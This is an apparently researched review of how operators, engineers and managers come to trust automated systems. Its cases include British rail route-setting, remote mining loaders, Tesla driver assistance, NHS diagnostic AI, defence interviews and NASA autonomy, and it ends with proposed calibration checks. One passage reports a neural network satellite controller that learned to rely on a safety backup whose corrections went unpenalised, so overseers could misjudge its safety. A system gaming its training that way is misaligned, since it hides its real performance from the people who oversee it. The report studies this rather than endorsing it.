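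Successful projects leave fewer records. Campbell and colleagues had planned to include them but could not find enough detailed accounts. Investigators also search hardest after a disaster, and a search of 600,000 pages from a successful aircraft programme might well turn up ignored warnings too. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, so those assumptions alone can't explain why the MAX crashed twice in five months.

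This objection applies less to some of the evidence. The two Lion Air crews flew the same aircraft with the same fault on consecutive days, and one landed safely with the help of a third pilot who understood what was happening. The comparison suggests that his understanding mattered, although the crews may have differed in other ways. Patriot's operational tests are also useful because the Army did not choose them for having ended badly, but Hawley gives no error rates. His 1992 warning came before the losses, but we would also need to count similar warnings that were not followed by losses to know how much weight such warnings deserve.

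## Do the findings hold outside military aviation?

Auto-GCAS rarely acts, but rail signallers, miners, drivers and doctors can work with automation all day. Their trust should therefore depend less on the makers' reputation than pilots' trust does, and more on their own understanding of the system. Most research in these workplaces covers only one or two of the three groups (operators, engineers and managers), so it tests only parts of the Air Force findings.

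### Rail signallers

Many British signallers work with Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show signallers which route it will set next. They can turn it off, but they more often leave it on and step in briefly, by blocking it on one stretch of track or setting a route before it does.

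Researchers watched 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They ran 24 90-minute sessions, with three signallers taking part twice. All had used ARS for at least five years. Every five seconds an observer noted whether the signaller was monitoring the screens, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated, such as chatting or reading a magazine. The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS, including "I trust ARS".

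On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening, but intervention ranged from 1% to 19%. Traffic at each workstation was nearly the same from one session to the next, so the researchers attributed much of the difference to the signallers. The researchers compared the people at each workstation and sorted them into groups with low, medium and high intervention.

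Signallers who intervened little gave significantly more favourable answers to seven of the 19 statements than those who intervened more. They reported trusting ARS more overall and better understanding how it works and why it makes its decisions. The groups differed significantly on only one of six statements about reliability and competence. The researchers concluded that in real safety-critical systems, understanding may matter more to trust than reliability or competence, although laboratory experiments had suggested the opposite.

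The Air Force test pilots had put false alarms first and reliability second. Both results could be right, because all the signallers agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, and a belief that everyone holds can't explain why some people intervene more than others. It may still explain why nearly all of them leave the system on. A signaller chose not to use it in only one session. Laboratory researchers vary a system's reliability on purpose, and Auto-GCAS had early faults that engineers later fixed, so reliability could affect trust more in those cases.

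The rail study also had too few people to rank the two reasons. The low group of eight and the high group of five differed by about 1.6 standard deviations on understanding how ARS works, and by about 1.4 on being able to rely on it. If the researchers tested all 19 statements against monitoring, intervention and unrelated activity, they ran 57 tests and would expect about three significant results by chance alone. They found nine, which suggests that trust and behaviour were related, but no single result is strong enough to survive a strict correction for so many tests.

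The researchers also didn't check whether the signallers who said they understood ARS could predict what it would do. There is some reason to doubt it, because signallers who intervened little were more inclined to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, even though it doesn't show its next route. Perhaps they liked the system and rated everything about it more generously. Intervening less could also lead to better understanding, rather than result from it, because a signaller who lets ARS run sees more of its decisions and may learn from them.

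The researchers counted every intervention as disuse, which seems too harsh. Most signallers thought ARS handled disruption badly, and if they were right, stepping in at such times shows good resolution. But most sessions ran smoothly, and nobody judged whether each intervention had helped. One signaller intervened very differently on two trouble-free days at the same workstation, so a 90-minute session may be a poor guide to how much someone usually relies on the system.

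The study included no engineers or managers. It suggests that understanding the machine may matter to operators, but it doesn't suggest that they need to understand the people who built it. Still, the engineers affected what signallers could know by building a system that doesn't show what it will do next.

### Two mines

At the Northparkes copper and gold mine in Australia, each operator in the surface control room typically runs three underground loaders. The operator fills a loader's bucket by remote control, and the loader then drives itself to the dumping point and back. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) reports findings from a visit to the mine and interviews with operators, safety staff and the project manager.

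The supplier kept staff at the mine, and operators maintained a list of problems and suggestions that led to many changes. One change reduced the number of fault alarms shown to operators. Engineers had needed these alarms while setting up the loaders, but many had no bearing on the operators' work, and operators had to acknowledge every one. At least once, an operator who had grown used to the alarms failed to react to a critical error.

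Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas, in *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, studied another underground mine, which began introducing automated loaders in 2022. They observed work there for three days and interviewed ten people: five control-room operators, a dispatcher, an electrician, two members of the automation team and a supervisor. The operators did not all describe the same alerts, so even people in the same role, using the same machines, evidently did not all have the same understanding of the system. Handovers between operators were short and inconsistent. Control-room operators also felt cut off from the crews underground, and some had lost interest in the weekly meeting.

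Operators at both mines found it hard to tell from a distance when a loader's wheels were slipping, which damages the wheels. Northparkes got a sensor that changes the colour of the wheels on the operator's screen when they slip. The other mine got an extra camera at the back of the loader. In both cases, operators' knowledge improved the machine, much as the Air Force pilots' knowledge had led to the nuisance budget.

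Neither study measured trust, so we can't tell whether these improvements raised it. Northparkes reported a 23% rise in daily output, but the loaders could also keep working through shift changes and blasting, which would raise output however well people worked together. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues chose the mine as an example of success, and its project manager co-wrote the paper. A less successful mine might also have had a supplier on site and a long list of suggestions.

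### Drivers who teach each other

Between March and July 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is only partly automated (Level 2) despite its name. Several said they had received little or no instruction from the manufacturer. They learned from YouTube, online groups, relatives and their own experiments. Some had heard from other users about sudden, needless braking or trouble merging before they experienced these problems.

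Operators can therefore build some shared understanding without the engineers. Several drivers also trusted the system for quite specific uses. One used it only in heavy traffic and on road trips, and another used it on a section of road that it handled well. But users can share only what they have noticed, and they may guess wrongly about what caused it.

The study included no engineers or managers. The researchers recruited the drivers through social media and personal referrals, and 15 of the 17 were in the highest category of use, at 90% or more. Drivers who had tried the system and given it up might have described it very differently.

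### Hospitals

Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, come closer to comparing the groups. They interviewed sixteen clinicians, nine patients and five employees of the developer about EchoGo Pro, software that interprets ultrasound scans of the heart, at two English hospitals that had tried it.

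One of the company's staff recalled that NHS England had asked whether the software could help to cut waiting lists. Clinicians also hoped that AI would save time, but they struggled to fit this software into their work and sometimes found it hard to produce images that it could process. They considered their own diagnoses better than the software's and relied on them when the two differed. We can't tell from the interviews which were right, but users' experience of the system differed from what people had hoped it would do.

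The company's five interviewees were its chief operating officer, a director of research operations, a services director, a project manager and a cardiac physiologist. Their views may be closer to those of managers than to those of software engineers. No hospital managers took part.

Baillie and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people assumed, though nobody had asked the patients, that patients were unconcerned about AI because they trusted their clinicians. In the interviews about EchoGo Pro, patients were much more likely than the other groups to worry that doctors would rely on AI too much. The two studies asked different people, but the contrast shows why it is worth checking what one group believes about another.

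For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) held interviews and focus groups with 40 people from all three groups in one NHS trust. Their table lists 28 clinicians, six developers and six administrators, but elsewhere they give the split as 20, ten and ten. Clinicians felt that they would ultimately be held responsible for harm to a patient, even when they had relied on the AI's output. Elish described operators in a similar position, who absorb the blame for a system.

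But the participants discussed whatever tools they knew, so a developer who trusted AI more than a nurse did might have had a different tool in mind. The researchers had also chosen accountability, transparency and bias as themes before they analysed the interviews, so finding all three is not surprising.

Some hospital evidence seems to support the rail result. According to *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of the clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable and accurate insights. But the first statement is about what would raise trust and the second is about how good AI is now, so a clinician who cared most about reliability could still agree with the first and reject the second.

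Hospital studies also offer some evidence that trust carries over, especially from one user to another. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a review of 27 studies, lists colleagues' recommendations and the developers' credibility among the influences on trust. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews with possible users of a heart-disease tool. Five of 11 health professionals thought it important that colleagues trusted and used the tool, and eight of 20 patients said they would trust it if their doctor did. Three patients said that, conversely, the tool could help them trust their doctor's diagnosis.

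Ten of the 11 professionals also wanted evidence that the tool was valid, so a colleague's approval alone was not enough for them. All 11 were describing what they thought would persuade them, which may differ from what does in practice.

### A defence organisation

For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people connected with British defence and security, including pilots, designers, trainers and human-factors specialists. They argue that the kind of trust people have depends on their role. In their account, people lower in the hierarchy tended to trust a system completely, often because a superior had told them to. Technical staff kept revising their trust as they used a system, and pilots wanted to know that they could take over.

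If this is right, the same briefing could affect each group differently. But ten interviewees is a very small sample for comparing several roles, and the paper quotes the same Army major to illustrate all three kinds of trust. The interviewees were also not all discussing the same system.

One interviewee, a software engineer who worked with underwater vehicles, knew how people had programmed them but still tended to treat them like dogs with some basic intuition. This suggests that engineers don't always work from a correct mental model of a machine, even when they know how it was programmed.

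The table shows how far each study covered the three groups.

| Workplace | Operators | Engineers | Managers | One system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail signalling | 21 signallers | None | None | Yes |
| Northparkes mine | Yes, number not given | None listed | Project manager | Yes |
| Mine automated from 2022 | 5 control-room operators | 2 automation staff | 1 supervisor | Yes |
| Tesla driving | 17 drivers | None | None | Yes, but it changed with updates |
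| Heart-scan software | 16 clinicians | 5 company staff in mixed roles | None from the hospitals | Yes |
| AI in one NHS trust | 28 clinicians | 6 developers | 6 administrators | No |
| Defence organisation | Some of the ten | Some of the ten | Few, if any | No |

Research on the mine automated from 2022 comes closest to covering all three groups on one system, but the mine's supervisor ran daily operations and may have had little say over funding or approval. None of these studies compared groups that understood each other well with groups that did not, so they can't test whether mutual understanding increases trust in the system.

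### Frameworks that still need testing

Other work proposes how the groups should relate to each other. In *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, Glomsrud and Bach (2023) use an autonomous ferry in Trondheim, Norway, to map who has to trust whom. Passengers depend on the manufacturer and the regulator for their safety. Manufacturers depend on their suppliers, and on passengers and operators to use the ferry as intended. Regulators and investors need manufacturers to follow the rules and operators to run the ferry as approved. The map usefully shows that manufacturers have to trust users too. However, it groups passengers with remote operators, who don't share the passengers' physical risk.

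Glomsrud and Bach illustrate their approach with fictional characters and two imagined outcomes. The ferry succeeds when everyone affected joins in early and fails when the developers work alone. Real projects might turn out this way, but invented stories aren't evidence that they do. Glomsrud and Bach work for DNV, which provides assurance (the systematic collection and communication of evidence), and they call assurance the only proven way to build the right kind of trust.

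They do cite a trial with real passengers, who became uncertain when the ferry stopped on the water without a clear reason. This fits the suggestion from rail research that people want to know why a machine is doing something.

Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, propose that military users need to trust five things: an AI system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and the organisation around it. They drew on earlier research and interviews, but did not test whether attending to all five makes trust better calibrated. Recent work on control rooms recommends a partnership between operators and automation, but this too is based on earlier publications rather than a new experiment.

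### When the system has learned its behaviour

Balis and O'Neill distinguish between AI that follows written rules and AI that learns from data. Rule-based systems are easier to explain, but learned systems such as neural networks can find patterns where there are no clear rules. An engineer could in principle trace the rule that made ARS hold back a late train. The engineers behind a neural network may know how they trained it and how often it is right, but not why it flagged a particular scan. They would then have no accurate model of that decision to share with the doctor.

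*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes research by Joshi and colleagues, who questioned 21 leaders at 15 American medical centres about tools that help clinicians deal with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The leaders reported more distrust and confusion with machine-learning tools than with rule-based ones. This evidence comes from people who introduced the tools, not directly from the clinicians who used them. The machine-learning tools may also have been newer, in which case some of the distrust could fade with experience.

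Engineers who can't explain each decision can still tell users where a system works well. The people Nouis and colleagues interviewed worried about poor results for minority patients and unusual cases. Suppose a tool is right in 873 of 900 common cases and 77 of 100 rare ones. It is 95% accurate overall, but a specialist who mostly sees rare cases should expect accuracy closer to 77%. Separate figures for common and rare cases would help her decide how much to trust it.

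An update can make such knowledge outdated. One Tesla driver told Mukherjee and colleagues that he had to start building trust again after each new version. Suppose a driver knows that his car handles eight of ten local junctions well and watches it closely at the other two. An update fixes those two, but the car now makes mistakes at one of the other eight, where he has learned to relax. The car makes mistakes in fewer places, yet he may be in more danger because his mental model is of the old version.

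Updates to rule-based software can cause the same problem, but engineers who change a rule can usually say which situations it affects. This may be much harder after they retrain a learned system. Updates also complicate research. Mukherjee and colleagues stopped at 17 interviews partly because later participants might have been describing different software.

A former test engineer interviewed by Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard thought users should stop expecting to predict exactly what a system will do, and should instead trust it to achieve the right outcome and find out why when it doesn't. This approach may suit a system that plans a route in advance, but it suits a collision-avoidance system less well because a pilot close to the ground needs to know when the aircraft will pull up.

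The supplier's position also matters. Balis and O'Neill argue that people who trust a mature AI system are usually trusting its provider as well. Scans analysed by EchoGo Pro left the hospital, and some patients and clinicians worried about confidentiality. An outside supplier may also have test results that operators never see, and may never hear about failures that operators notice. At Northparkes, the supplier's staff were on site and could quickly pass operators' complaints to the designers, whereas the Tesla drivers relied mostly on each other.

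## What can a project do to build shared understanding and check it?

Few projects can keep engineers and operators in the same place, as the Northparkes mine did. The engineers usually work elsewhere and often finish before most operators start, so a project has to arrange for the groups to compare what they believe about the system, preferably before anyone's life depends on it.

A project can start with its list of requirements. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) argues that developers should ask users what they will need to know, then design the system to provide it and test that it does. In its example, a soldier driving in a convoy of partly driverless trucks needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Developers could let the soldier ask "what if" questions and get answers in ordinary language. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark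 and colleagues, 2017) proposes training people on realistic scenarios and making the system's workings visible, so that designer, tester and user understand its behaviour and purpose in the same way. Both ideas are sensible, but they are recommendations, not experimental results. Konaev and colleagues also found that few American military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly.

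### The Trust Readiness Levels

NASA has used Technology Readiness Levels since the 1970s to describe how mature a technology is. Hobbs and colleagues proposed a similar nine-level scale for trust. They illustrated it with an imaginary company that trains a neural network to steer one spacecraft towards another and dock with it.

| Level | Who judges | What the level requires | Docking example |
|---|---|---|---|
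| 1 | Designer | The concept's performance is acceptable | The approach seems reasonable |
| 2 | Designer | Performance is understandable | The simulated spacecraft behaves as the designer expected |
| 3 | Tester | Performance is acceptable and understandable | Simulated tests go acceptably |
| 4 | Tester | The same, in varied conditions, including ones that could cause errors | Performance is acceptable in varied conditions |
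| 5 | Operator | Performance is acceptable and understandable in a simulated environment | A demonstration on the ground, with a stand-in for the spacecraft, is acceptable |
| 6 | Operator | The same, in a relevant environment | Performance on the flight hardware is acceptable |
| 7 | Operator | The same, in real operation | The system is acceptable for a set of planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | Operator | The same, in varied conditions, including ones known to cause errors | It is acceptable from various starting positions, and for inspection and formation flying as well as docking |
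| 9 | All operators | Everyone accepts and understands it in varied conditions | Operators universally accept the system and ask for it |

Operators have no formal say until level 5, but Hobbs and colleagues want developers to involve them from the start. In the docking example, operators comment on an early prototype, first saying which settings they would like to adjust and later what data they need to see.

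The scale's main weakness is that operators can find a system acceptable because they overestimate it. Patriot's crews, commanders and developers all accepted its automatic mode before the losses in Iraq. The requirement that people also understand the system should prevent this, but the scale includes no method for testing understanding. From level 3 onwards, even the docking example mentions only whether performance is acceptable. A tester could check understanding by asking operators to predict what the spacecraft will do in a given situation, then running the test.

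Hobbs and colleagues pair the trust scale with another nine-level scale for the maturity of the autonomous system. High trust in an immature system suggests overconfidence, and low trust in a mature one suggests underconfidence. Comparing the two scales gives a rough check on whether trust is well calibrated, but a mature system can still be unreliable in a particular situation, and neither scale measures the failure rate.

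The levels cover designers, testers and operators but not managers, so a system could pass every level while the manager who approves changes to it knows little about its faults, as happened with MCAS. A project could fix this by asking the manager, before each approval, to name the conditions in which testers saw errors. The level number alone won't give the manager this information. The summary of ITEC's conference talk *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that decision makers and developers already struggle to interpret technology readiness levels as signs of trust.

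Level 9 could also lead managers to put pressure on sceptics. If one doubtful operator can keep a programme from reaching the top level, managers have a reason to persuade him or leave him out of the survey, even if he has noticed a real fault.

### Has anyone used the scale?

Hobbs and colleagues called their definitions a starting point and asked people who applied them to report back, whether or not it went well. In *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, Dickinson, Grouchy and colleagues (2025) have since used the scale to plan a lunar construction mission, assigning trust levels to four phases. In the mission, a robotic arm on a stationary lander would dig up soil and pack it into containers.

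| Phase | Who controls the arm | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Ground testing | Software, in simulations and on test equipment | 4 |
| Remote control | People on Earth, with some help from software | 1–4 |
| Supervised autonomy | Software, with people approving its plans | 5–6 |
| Full autonomy | Software, with people checking occasionally | 7–8 |

These levels are based on the stage of testing, without asking anyone what they accept or understand, so the scale is little more than a second measure of technical progress. The level can also fall from 4 to 1 when the mission reaches the Moon, although nobody has lost any trust.

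Dickinson and colleagues usefully add a required number of trials for each task, with a minimum of ten for this mission. Ten trials without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 26%. To show with 95% confidence that a task succeeds at least 99.7% of the time, a threshold they give as an example, the arm would need about 1,000 trials without a failure. Ten may be enough for an arm that can't reach anyone and works by itself only after the main mission is over, but would be far too few for an arm working beside astronauts.

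Hobbs's later paper with Lyons and colleagues, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), describes a prototype interface for supervising satellites controlled by neural networks. Engineers revised the interface with members of the US Space Force but left studies of how well it works for operators to future work, so the project does not reach the fifth level's test.

The programme's satellites had a safety backup that corrected dangerous commands. When engineers trained a neural network with the backup running and did not penalise it for triggering corrections, the network came to depend on the backup in risky situations. An operator who judged performance only by the absence of collisions could easily credit the network for safety that the backup provided.

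### Letting the system propose before it acts

In a gradual handover, the system at first chooses actions without carrying them out. Operators compare its choices with their own and let it do more of the task as they gain confidence.

NASA's rover teams introduced AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for a rover's instruments to examine, in stages. They sent it to the rover Opportunity in December 2009, almost six years after the rover landed, when the main mission was over and the team could accept more risk. At first they let AEGIS carry out only some of the steps in planning an observation. They gradually added more steps and finally allowed it to make the observation.

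AEGIS's success on Opportunity did not convince everyone working on the next rover, Curiosity. There AEGIS would aim a laser that can vaporise rock and could damage the rover, whereas on Opportunity it had only pointed a camera. Most of the laser team had not worked on Opportunity. According to Dickinson and colleagues, the developers had to show this team separately that the software was safe. They built checks into AEGIS that excluded dangerous targets, and kept all the older checks that the team already trusted. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rovers, says AEGIS was uploaded in October 2015 and entered routine use in May 2016.

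NASA introduced a program that schedules the Perseverance rover's activities. Operators had used a version of it on the ground since landing, so they knew its logic before the rover began scheduling for itself. They also took a training course called Flight School, and engineers, scientists and instrument operators rehearsed together for several days.

A project can also hand over control to an automated system by removing approval steps over time. In 2007 the Orbital Express mission tested whether one satellite could dock with another and service it. At first the satellites stopped after every command and waited for people on the ground to approve the next one. The team removed these stops over several months, and the satellites completed the last and most complex exercise without stopping for approval.

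Approvals help only if people check what they approve. On the International Space Station, a robotics program that asked for frequent approvals created a risk that operators would become complacent. An operator who approves everything will have a good record as long as most proposals are good. A project could test whether operators are checking proposals by mixing some deliberately bad ones into a simulator session.

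The errors that remain may also become harder to spot. Another computer program for the space station plans the movements of robotic arms, and staff checked its plans less as their confidence grew. It now makes few errors, but they are often so subtle that only an expert can find them. NASA is still working out how much planning new staff should learn to do by hand before they use the program.

The evidence for gradual handover comes mainly from people who worked on successful missions. They describe growing confidence but don't report measurements of trust, and no comparable mission handed over control all at once. Gradual handover also requires time to consider each proposal, which a pilot in a dive doesn't have. A collision-avoidance system could still run silently during ordinary flights and record when it would have pulled up, so engineers and pilots could review the record together.

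### Working out who needs what from whom

Operators and engineers may watch a system for months without noticing that they disagree about who should handle a particular problem. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed interdependence analysis to raise such questions during design. Designers divide a task into the abilities it requires and rate how well each person or machine could do the work or help another do it.

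Whoever does the work gets one of four ratings: can do it all, can do it all but not completely reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. Helpers are also rated in one of four ways: their help could improve efficiency, their help could improve reliability, their help is essential, or they cannot help. Here is an invented row for the docking spacecraft, shown vertically to make it easier to read.

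| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability required | Judging whether the other spacecraft is spinning too fast to dock with |
| If the software does it | It can do it all, but not with complete reliability |
| The operator as helper | Could improve reliability |
| If the operator does it | Can contribute but needs help, because the video arrives late |
| The software as helper | Essential |
| What the operator must be able to see | The estimated spin and how uncertain it is |
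| What the operator must be able to predict | The spin at which the software will back away |
| What the operator must be able to direct | An order to back away sooner |

The last three entries turn the goal of shared understanding into features that engineers can build. For example, an operator who can't see the estimated spin can't help in practice, even if the plan gives him that role.

Johnson's team used the method to design its robot's controls for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster-response robots, and came second in the 2015 final. This shows the method is practical, but the team had many other strengths that may explain its placing, and the competition did not measure trust. The ratings may be only the designers' guesses, so engineers and operators could fill in the table separately and then discuss the rows where they differ.

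### Training people in each other's jobs

Cross-training teaches team members about one another's roles through explanation, observation or swapping places. In two experiments published in 2002, Michelle Marks and colleagues gave some three-person teams this training before a simulated mission. The training made members' mental models of how to work together more similar. Teams with more similar models coordinated better, and those that coordinated better performed better.

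Research suggests that team training in general is worthwhile. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Eduardo Salas and colleagues estimated its correlation with team performance at 0.39. If half the teams were trained, they would perform about 0.85 standard deviations better than the rest on average. But in an earlier meta-analysis, Salas and two other colleagues attributed most of the benefit to coordination training and found little benefit from cross-training.

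These studies examined how people work with one another, so they offer no direct evidence about trust in automation. An experiment by Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah comes closer. In it, 36 people taught a robot to share an assembly task, either by swapping roles with it or by rewarding its good choices. When they later worked with the robot, people who had swapped roles spent 41% less time waiting than those who had given rewards, and 71% more time moving at the same time as the robot. They also reported more trust in the robot.

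It isn't clear that understanding the robot produced this trust, because the robot also learned from the swaps and may have become a better partner. Nikolaidis and Shah also did not test whether the extra trust was well calibrated.

Engineers and managers can't swap jobs with a fighter pilot, but they could sit in a simulator while alarms sound, and pilots could help analyse test data. No experiment described here tested such exchanges among the three groups. The exchanges are inexpensive enough to try, provided the project checks what people learned as well as whether they enjoyed taking part.

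### A check that a project could run

A project can combine cross-group prediction with its own test data. The procedure below is a proposal that nobody has yet tested as a whole.

1. Write questions about specific situations, covering when the system will act, when it will fail and who must respond.
2. Ask operators, engineers and managers to answer alone, and then to predict how each of the other groups will answer. Someone outside the chain of command should collect the answers, so that a pilot can admit to not knowing something.
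3. Compare each group's answers with the other groups' predictions, and then with test results.
4. Assign every mismatch to training, redesign or a change in responsibility, and name the person who will deal with it.

Suppose a project tries this on a collision-avoidance system and gets these invented results. The numbers are each group's median answers.

| Question | Pilots | Engineers | Managers | Test result |
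|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a steep dive, how long before the last possible moment does the pull-up start? | 0.5 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| In how many of 100 dives into a narrow valley does it start too late? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Who must notice that the terrain map is out of date? | Ground crew | Pilot | Pilot | 3 of 10 pilots noticed |

On the first question, the engineers and managers predicted that pilots would say 1.2 seconds. That is the correct figure for the aircraft, but the pilots gave a different answer, so they may mistake a normal pull-up for a fault. Because the pull-up falls within the 1.5 seconds that test pilots accepted, the project should correct the mismatch through training and then ask the pilots again. If they now know the figure but still find the pull-up too early, the project should treat the problem as one for redesign.

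On the second question, every group gave the same answer and correctly predicted that the others would too. A project that only compared the groups with each other would have found no problem. But nine late pull-ups in 100 are too many to put down to chance if the true rate is 2%. The engineers need to find the cause and change the design. Until they do, someone has to tell the pilots about the late pull-ups, and the managers should decide whether to restrict flights in narrow valleys.

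The answers to the third question show that nobody is checking the map's date. The pilots correctly predicted that the engineers and managers would name the pilot, so they knew about the disagreement, but nobody had settled it. More training might help a few more pilots notice an old map, but a pilot has little time to check one in flight and could be blamed for missing it. The managers should make a named member of the ground crew responsible for checking the map's date before take-off, and give that person the authority to stop the flight.
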